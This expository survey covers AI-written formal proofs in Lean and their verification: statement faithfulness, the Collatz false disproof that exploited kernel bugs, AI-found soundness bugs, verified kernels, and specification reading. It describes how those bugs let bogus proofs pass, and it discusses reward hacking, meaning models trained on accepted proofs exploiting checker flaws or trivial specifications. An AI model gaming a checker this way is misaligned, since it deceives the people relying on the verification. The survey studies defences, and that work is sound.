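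Tau Ceti also uses AI reviewers, which are instructed to look for mistranslations and vacuously true statements, according to Lean's package page for its review tool. Such reviewers can fail badly. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations, and had relied mainly on other AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues collect Lean users' reactions. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. In October, Hales still listed the project among the year's milestones.

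Hales mentions an even more ambitious project, which aims to translate all known mathematics and whose founder invites people to imagine the next trillion lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the aim but deeply concerned about the hurry. They expect that a poor job would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. The examples above point to one danger. A wrong definition in a shared library changes the meaning of every later theorem that uses it, even if all the proofs are valid.

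### When the Lean proof differs from the prose proof

Even if a reader has checked that the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof may follow a different argument from the one in the paper. This happened when Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a wrong factorization and it returned a correct Lean proof. They find this unsurprising, given how such systems work. The AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the required statement, and nothing in that loop tests whether the code still follows the original reasoning. If the original reasoning is wrong, the loop even rewards the AI for abandoning it.

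Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One of its lemmas concerns an equation Nφ = F, in which N is the derivative in a fixed direction on a torus (a square with opposite edges glued together). The lemma bounds the solution φ, also written N⁻¹F, in terms of F. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are:

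- Prose: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the prose version uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean version uses m + 5, so the Lean lemma is weaker.

The extra derivative comes from a small difference in method. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Solving the equation can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ. The result is at most about |k|⁻³, and the sum of |k|⁻³ over all frequencies is finite in two dimensions, which gives the bound. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that sums |k|⁻⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative of F.

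In this case both versions appear to be right. The exponents in the prose argument add up, and the weaker lemma was enough to complete the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's prose proof is correct.

Their other example involves a larger change. In proving that two solutions of the equations must coincide, the paper bounds a term containing the pressure, using a single measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of their difference, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The Lean proof takes a different route that avoids a theorem the paper cites from the literature. Its bound also holds at every moment, rather than at almost every moment as in the paper.

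As Bastounis and colleagues accept, the theorem stands however many mistakes the prose may contain, because the formal statement has a valid proof. The Millennium problem was a yes-or-no question, and anyone who only wants the answer can ignore the paper. But a mathematician who wants to learn the method, or to use the lemma with four derivatives elsewhere, depends on prose that Lean has not checked, so that prose needs refereeing like any other. For the 38 or so theorems whose Lean code leaves out the main result, the prose is the only evidence for that result.

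### Does ambiguity rule out reliable translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no translator could avoid such problems in general. They support this with a theorem that resolving ambiguities, by which they mean hidden assumptions that something exists, is harder than the halting problem.

A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which a given polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It might then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation.

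A careless translation will still compile. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, just as `deriv` returns 0 where a function has no derivative. So n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity because 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, even though the textbook's definition doesn't specify a number.

On this view, a faithful translator must first find out whether n exists. That is extremely hard in general because polynomial equations can encode computer programs. For any program there is a polynomial, with nine unknowns besides n, whose equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Deciding whether the equation has no solution for some n therefore means deciding whether the program runs forever on some input. Even a device that could tell whether the program halts on any single input would not be enough, since there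 are infinitely many inputs to check. Bastounis and colleagues also show how to make the question harder without limit by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n.

The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on the translation of actual papers. It applies to a translator that must give the right verdict on every text in an infinite family and may never answer "I don't know", a standard no human translator meets either. Mathematicians also tend to prove that an object exists before they use it, which people who write business rules, for example, seldom do. When they give that proof, the text contains what the translator needs. Where the text lacks such a proof, the translator can write the assumption into the formal statement, as in "*if* n is the smallest such number, then the identity holds". This makes an unconditional claim conditional, which one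 could call unfaithful, but it also shows the reader exactly what the author assumed.

The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because the AI only had to find some valid proof of the theorem, not because of undecidable questions. A different acceptance test could catch them, and AI can help run it. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each discrepancy, with page and line numbers, in under four minutes. However, they had told it where to look, and they describe checking by hand as delicate and very slow.

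### FYAN: an attempt to audit meaning

In *FYAN*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) present a system that compares each formal statement with its source before the search for a proof begins. A language model first breaks the prose statement into its logical parts and supports them with literal quotations. It does this without seeing the Lean version, which could bias its reading, and then reviews the result in a separate call. Ordinary software then splits both statements into objects, assumptions and conclusions. The model pairs these pieces and describes how each pair is related. If the source assumes that x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean statement assumes only x > 0, then x < 1 has no match and the software records an omission.

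Fixed rules, not the model, grade each pair from 0 to 3. The whole statement gets the lowest grade of any pair, so many good matches cannot make up for one bad mismatch. The rules also distinguish mismatches that make the Lean statement stronger than the source from those that make it weaker. A Lean statement may safely assume less than the source or conclude more, because proving it also proves the original. Leaving out the assumption x < 1 is harmless in this way, as long as the theorem is still true without it. OpenAI's lemma with the fifth derivative, however, is weaker than the prose version.

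By default, FYAN sends even harmless changes back for repair. On a more lenient setting, it accepts them if the system can also prove, in Lean, that the changed statement implies a more literal version. The kernel checks that implication but cannot check that the literal version matches the source, so FYAN still relies on the language model's comparison for that.

Zhao and colleagues tested the FYAN audit on 300 pairs of prose and Lean statements, half of which experts had labelled inconsistent. The audit caught 87% of the inconsistent pairs, while the same model caught 82% when asked only for a verdict on each pair. The audit was less accurate overall because it raised 39 false alarms, compared with 8 for the verdicts alone. Zhao and colleagues think this is a good trade because a false alarm adds one more round of translation, while a missed error can go unnoticed in every theorem that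 builds on it.

They also rechecked the experts' labels against a single criterion. Of the 150 pairs that experts had labelled consistent, 56 changed to inconsistent, and no label changed in the other direction. On the revised labels, FYAN caught 78% of the inconsistent pairs and the direct verdicts caught 64%, so FYAN still missed about 46 of 206. Some of the 56 changes may reflect a stricter criterion rather than an oversight by the experts. But if many were oversights, having an expert read the formal statement, the usual remedy for a doubtful translation, is much less reliable than the kernel's check of the proof.

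## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, July 2026: can the checker be trusted against a capable AI?

Comparing a formal statement with its source is worthwhile only if the kernel rejects bad proofs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository showing that the kernel did not always reject them. The repository contained a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is an open problem. The conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every starting number leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

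Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the contradiction from which any claim follows. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. They released a patched version the same day. According to the release notes, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug also worked against comparator, which relies on the kernel to check the proof itself.

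*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online post about such attacks, describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar co-wrote and that has been formally proved correct. Kumar was not trying to fool anyone for long, and anyone who reviewed the repository, including Claude, could find the trick.

### Why the trick needed two bugs

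The bug in Lean concerned *inductive types*, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. A definition is *nested* if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles "list of trees" by generating an equivalent auxiliary type, which it then checks.

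Some types have a parameter that isn't used to build their members. The auxiliary type did not include such a parameter, so the kernel dropped it without checking it. An attacker could give the parameter a value that broke the typing rules and use it to derive `False`.

Nanoda did check that parameter, so most invalid expressions would have failed there. But nanoda had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that extract one component from a structure. A projection names the structure's type, and nanoda did not verify the name. Kumar's proof therefore hid a projection with the wrong type name in the parameter that Lean's official kernel ignored. Nanoda examined the projection and accepted it. Without its bug, either kernel would have rejected the proof.

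Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have caught the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the timing could instead be explained by the recent arrival of models strong enough to find the Lean bug. De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works if users keep both kernels current. Otherwise, an attacker can use a public bug report against anyone who has not updated.

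### More bugs, found with AI

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The paper describes Mario Carneiro's project of the same name, a Lean checker written in Lean, which he is trying to prove correct. He had earlier proved that Lean 3's logic is consistent if standard set theory with some additional axioms is consistent. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, including nested inductive types, so his proof no longer applied directly. *Lean4Lean* treats this as a cautionary tale about rewriting a system and hoping to make fewer mistakes.

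In 2026 AI models became good at finding those mistakes. In March, Tristan Stérin found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel with the help of AI. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published the disproof, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug was less serious because exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and that comparator was not affected.

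After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel for mistakes with a cybersecurity AI system. The first batch led to six fixes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of the mistakes. Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). All three need specially constructed input, so they threaten people checking untrusted proofs more than people checking their own.

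One of the three bugs involved the kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal. The kernel's equality test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes misses an equality, so it may confirm that a equals b and b equals c but not that a equals c. Once the kernel had confirmed the first two equalities, it stored all three expressions as one group and would then accept that a equals c. Its results therefore depended on what it had checked before, and a carefully ordered input could make two parts of the same definition disagree. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

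Another bug let a proof writer extract data from a proof. Lean forbids this because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If one proof of a statement contained the number 3 and another contained 7, and Lean let users read the numbers out, they could prove that 3 equals 7. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof here too, so separately written kernels can share a weakness, and someone can fool both without combining two different bugs.

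The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts how many places use each object. If an attacker pushed this counter past its 32-bit limit, it wrapped around, and the runtime could free memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to construct a proof of `False`. A kernel that implemented every logical rule correctly would still have been vulnerable if it used the same runtime.

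### Have AI agents exploited such bugs on their own?

In all of these cases, people were looking for bugs or wanted to demonstrate one. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. In December 2025, Jason Rute similarly wrote on the Lean community's discussion board that AI systems rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a proof look believable, though he thought this could become more common (Rute, 2025).

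AI models may learn to exploit flaws in Lean, because companies can train them by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and a successful exploit earns the same reward as a correct proof. Max and Thomas, who contributed to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will escape prompt detection. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and its flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it. The flaw can be either a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement being proved.

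Max argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat. He is also unsure whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately or whether some turned up because a model was cheating. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that experts will notice. Lean lets them inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that passes one test tends to fail others. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error when written as ordinary Lean source, because the software that translates source code for the kernel checks the parameter that the kernel missed. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

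Breitner is well placed to hear of such attempts, but he would not have heard of an exploit that nobody has discovered. Besides, a reader who assumes the AI did not try to cheat is still trusting the sender, which a proof assistant is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Paulson and de Moura on second checkers

Lawrence Paulson, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), compares storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. In the Collatz case, he writes, Lean's kernel did fail, but the second checker failed too.

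Paulson also thinks that storing proofs led to the failure, because the systems that store them are the ones that put complicated features such as inductive types into the kernel. Isabelle and the related HOL systems construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but the constructions stay outside the kernel, so a mistake in one of them cannot create a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. He recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to readers who care about soundness above all.

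De Moura's postmortem appeared two days later and defends stored proofs, though in response to a different proposal. The Collatz exploit relied on *metaprogramming*, in which users write programs that run inside Lean and can send definitions directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting this feature, which De Moura calls misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad input on its own, in its own process, whatever the input's source. De Moura considers this separation one of the main advantages of storing proofs.

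The later bugs weaken Paulson's claim about independent checkers. Nanoda would have stopped every exploit in OpenAI's first batch, although people found those bugs by searching for them, not because nanoda had flagged a suspicious proof. It did accept the bogus proof that extracted data. Still, defeating several up-to-date kernels is harder for an attacker than defeating a single kernel.

Colleagues who trust one another may not need that protection. Andrej Bauer observed on his blog, Mathematics and Computation (2016), that mathematics is a cooperative activity in which people can easily deal with mistakes, and that an adversarial setting has different requirements. A reader who receives a proof from an unfamiliar AI system is in an adversarial setting. That reader can check a stored proof without running any of the AI's code.

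Paulson's complaint about large kernels is stronger. Stored proofs do not seem to be the cause, though, because de Bruijn wanted both stored proofs and a short checker. Breitner has since shown that much of what Paulson recommends is possible in Lean. His tool lean-inductive-models can construct any inductive type that Lean allows from five basic ones, and it produces ordinary Lean proofs that the result follows the expected rules. It also catches both exploits that OpenAI's agent wrote for the equality bug. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

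### Proving the checker correct

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by adding a command called `lake check` in version 4.35, released in October. It exports a proof as data and checks it again inside a sandbox, using the official kernel without the rest of Lean. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also checks the proof with nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels called con-leche and con-ron. It then runs the official kernel a second time, with a memory manager that stops the program when it detects corrupted memory.

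Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean to have a finished proof of consistency. According to de Moura, Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, the whole collection has a model in set theory. Such a model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each expression of the type. `False` is a type with no members, so its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

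Breitner first tried a less ambitious approach. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. Whenever the checker simplified one expression to another, it would also prove that both stood for the same set. This would have given a guarantee for each accepted proof without a general theorem about the checker, but it was too slow. For example, to simplify a function applied to an argument, the checker had to confirm again that the argument belonged to the function's domain. Con-leche doesn't need to justify each step this way, because its consistency proof already covers every possible input. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

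The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking procedure and answers the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed, but it depends on its own assumptions.

It assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as powerful as Lean cannot prove its own consistency. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall earlier results that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if a certain extension of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. The extension adds infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino show that the two systems also prove the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of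 them. A mathematician who accepts this set theory therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic on such questions.

The consistency proof is also a Lean proof, and the official kernel checked it. This is somewhat circular, since con-leche exists because people had doubts about that kernel. But the circularity does harm only if the proof exploits a bug in the official kernel, and a sceptic can check the proof with other kernels. As with any formal statement, people also have to read the theorem to check that it expresses consistency.

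Finally, con-leche is a compiled program that depends on Lean's compiler, runtime and library for large numbers. The bug in the 32-bit counter showed that this dependence is a real danger. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking procedure. De Moura reasons that any errors left in con-leche are most likely to be in Lean's compiler or runtime, and that Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same errors. A false proof that passed both programs would probably need a separate fault in each.

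Lean4lean is still useful because it follows the official kernel's code much more closely than con-leche does, but for the same reason it also had the Collatz bug. Carneiro had not yet verified the part that handles inductive types, and de Moura expects that trying to would have exposed the mistake. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI system had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

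### The Riemann hypothesis

A much more important test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had tried since 1859 to prove the hypothesis, which is a claim about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and also establishes the corresponding result for a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

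Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it the same day and posted the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the files compiled, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean accepted every file, although five calculations first hit its default step limit.

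However, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest version of Lean returned no verdict. The proof contains a kind of inductive type that they did not support, so Sutherland had to use a newer development version of con-leche. This did not count against the proof, because con-leche's theorem guarantees only that it will not accept a false proof, not that it will accept every valid one.

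On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the result and certified that it passed all four of Buzzard's tests. The formal statement was Mathlib's own, which experts had already vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. By then con-ron and several checkers from other programmers had accepted it. The checkers worked on the exported data, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not reach them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check with Lean's kernel and nanoda, starting from Alpöge's published files, and also found no errors.

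The case for the theorem does not depend on Claude's honesty, although Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. Claude's involvement would be a serious objection if con-leche had been the only checker. But Bailey wrote nanoda, the official kernel is older than any of these models, and other people reproduced the results on their own machines.

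Confidence in the proof did depend almost entirely on the checkers, because no one could yet follow the argument. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a draft guide, *The Alpöge–Claude proof of the Riemann hypothesis explained for the Riemann zeta function*, written with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. In July, people could find the trick by looking through Kumar's repository. Nobody can read 17 million lines in a day, so the kernels have to catch any such trick in a proof of that size.

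## AI-written proofs about software: can people read the specification?

To check what Alpöge proved, a mathematician can compare the formal statement with a question people have asked since 1859. For software, there is rarely such a long-standing question. Before anyone can prove a program correct, somebody has to write a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. A reader who wants to rely on the proof then has to judge whether the specification describes the right behavior.

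### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large amounts of random data and check for crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. Even eight bytes of data can take about 18 billion billion values, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all.

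The project turned each test into a claim that the compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A typical memory error is writing past the end of the space reserved for some data, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expects to hold at that point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved 239 of these claims, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

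To define "exits normally" exactly, the proofs use a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The model doesn't cover programs that run several threads (sequences of instructions) at once, programs that load library code from separate files, or hardware faults, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

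Also, most laptops and servers have x86 processors, which run different machine code from that in these proofs. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. Both projects' proofs are about compiled code, so the reader doesn't have to trust the compiler.

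Proofs like these used to take a huge amount of human work. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

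The comparison makes Claude's achievement look greater than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the code meets a detailed specification of its behaviour, which is a much stronger claim than that a program never crashes. A program that ignores its input and exits immediately would satisfy the weaker claim, as would an image library that decodes every photograph as a black square.

This weakness matters little for existing code, since people wrote the libraries to do something useful and others already use them. It matters more for code that Claude changed. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A patch that rejected every file that was hard to handle would also make the proof succeed. Somebody therefore has to check that a patched library still does its job, because the no-crash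 proof doesn't show that it does.

*ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges in its report that the adequacy of the specifications and machine models limits the guarantee. Rocq can't confirm that the modeled processor behaves like a real one, or that users needed nothing more than the absence of crashes.

In two smaller experiments, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. In one, it proved that the Linux implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. That standard is written in prose, so the reader also has to trust that it was translated faithfully into formal language. The other experiment produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of Python's rules. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95%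 of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Such a test can expose a serious mistake in the formal rules even if nobody reads them, much as the Liquid Tensor team's examples could expose a wrong definition.

### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Sorting a list of numbers shows how easily a specification can omit something. The obvious requirement is that the output be in order. The following lines of Lean state this requirement and prove that a useless program meets it:

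```lean
def Ordered (l : List Nat) : Prop := l.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def badSort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (l : List Nat) : Ordered (badSort l) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a list as ordered if no number in it is larger than a later one. `badSort` ignores its input and returns the empty list, `[]`. The theorem states that the output of `badSort` is always ordered. Lean accepts the proof because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

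The author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Even someone who notices the omission can get the repair wrong. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3:

| Output | In order | Same length as input | Same values appear | Each value appears equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no | no |
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
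| 1, 1, 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A specification that required order, the same length and the same values would still accept 1, 1, 3. It should instead require order and that each value appear as often in the output as in the input, which in Lean is `∀ x, (sort l).count x = l.count x`. The sorting example in Nagashima's ProofStudio, a website where learners can try five proof assistants, uses these two requirements. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both. The requirements don't limit how long the program may take. If the list contained customers sorted by age, they also wouldn't determine which of two 40-year-olds comes first.

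A human programmer is unlikely to write `badSort` by accident. But training that rewards accepted proofs would favour it, because it is much easier to find than a real sorting program.

### Checking the question instead of the answer

To review sorting code, a person normally has to follow the algorithm, which may be intricate. If the code comes with a proof, they can read the two requirements instead, which stay the same however complicated the algorithm is. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He relies on the proof checker to reject any invalid proof the model writes. Kernel bugs like those of July 2026 are an exception, since they could let one through.

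In *Asking the Right Question*, Brando Miranda of Stanford (2026) turns this into a general principle for supervising AI: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." He offers it as a form of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a proof of hundreds of pages but a statement that fits on one line. The reader only has to compare that line with the intended question. Miranda accepts that this still requires a real understanding of the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and he considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

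How much reading this saves depends on the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents proved, for example, that an attacker who steals someone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs take up about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. A reader has to trust only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines would still fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page. An AI agent also wrote the specifications, under human guidance.

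People have even less to read if a single rule generates many specifications. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for code translated from Rocq to Lean. Every translated file must match its original, so people define the rule once and the number of verified files can grow without more human review. Anthropic's project benefited in the same way, because not crashing means the same thing for an image library as for an XML reader. The approach is less useful for requirements that differ between customers, such as what a particular hospital needs from its appointment system.

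Sometimes an AI system also writes the formal description of the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. They welcome this but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, since a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with that work, but the sorting example supports their point.

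Miranda also suggests that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. Even if he is right, his division of labour works only if people can tell a good formal statement from a bad one.

### Experiments on readers

There is little evidence on whether people can read specifications, and most of it is discouraging. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge whether specifications would keep a simulated robot safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about time, such as staying away from an opponent until a certain moment. Participants saw them as formulas, prose or diagrams.

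On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they were more accurate on valid ones than on invalid ones. They were about equally confident whether right or wrong, and those who knew formal verification were especially prone to overconfidence. The bias towards approval is a problem for Miranda's proposal, which relies on the human reader mainly to catch invalid specifications.

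In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues (2022) looked for specific misunderstandings of a related language, linear temporal logic. Over two years, they gave researchers and learners three written surveys and held one round of think-aloud sessions. One common mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that doesn't contain it. For example, the formula for "if the light is red, it is green at the next step" constrains only the first moment unless the writer adds the symbol for "always", though many readers would assume it applies throughout. Participants made the most errors when translating English into formulas, which is mildly encouraging for people who only have to read what an AI system wrote.

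The rules that control access to files in cloud storage are a more everyday kind of formal text. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) cites leaks at Dow Jones, Verizon and Microsoft Azure in which the systems followed their rules exactly, but the administrators had misunderstood what those rules allowed.

In one example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics but nothing else. The musician's policy for Amazon's cloud first allows everyone to read every file. It then denies access to every file except those whose paths match `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` or `lyrics/A1/*.txt`, where the asterisk stands for any text. The policy does what the musician wants because a denial overrides a permission, but to see this, the reader has to work through an exception to a denial.

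Vatsa and colleagues built a tool called PolicySummarizer that works out what a policy allows:

1. The tool turns the policy into a logical formula that a request satisfies exactly when the policy allows it.
2. From the formula it builds a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that accepts the permitted requests and no others.
3. It converts the automaton into a regular expression, a pattern that matches exactly the file paths people may access.
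4. A language model shortens the pattern, and the tool measures how closely the short version agrees with the exact one.

In the musician's case, the exact pattern had more than 4,000 characters, and the short one had two parts, one for the songs and one for the lyrics. To measure agreement, the tool divides the number of paths that both patterns match by the number that at least one of them matches. If the exact pattern matches 100 paths and the short one matches 90 of these plus 10 others, the score is 90/110, or 0.82. The user sets a minimum score, and the tool returns the exact pattern if the short one falls below it. A high score may not be enough, because a single extra path matched by the short pattern could lead to confidential files. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect score for high-stakes reviews. Even a perfect score covers only paths up to a set length, which was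 100 characters in their tests on Amazon policies.

Forty-one graduate students and software engineers with moderate experience of Amazon's cloud took part in a test of PolicySummarizer. In one task, they audited a policy in which several restrictive rules distracted from a single rule that opened all the storage. In the other, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. Everyone did each task first with the raw policy text and then with PolicySummarizer.

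| What participants had to do | Correct with raw text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy exposes | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name an exposed path outside a given folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| List the paths a change added (none) | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| List the paths a change removed (none) | 39.0% | 92.7% |

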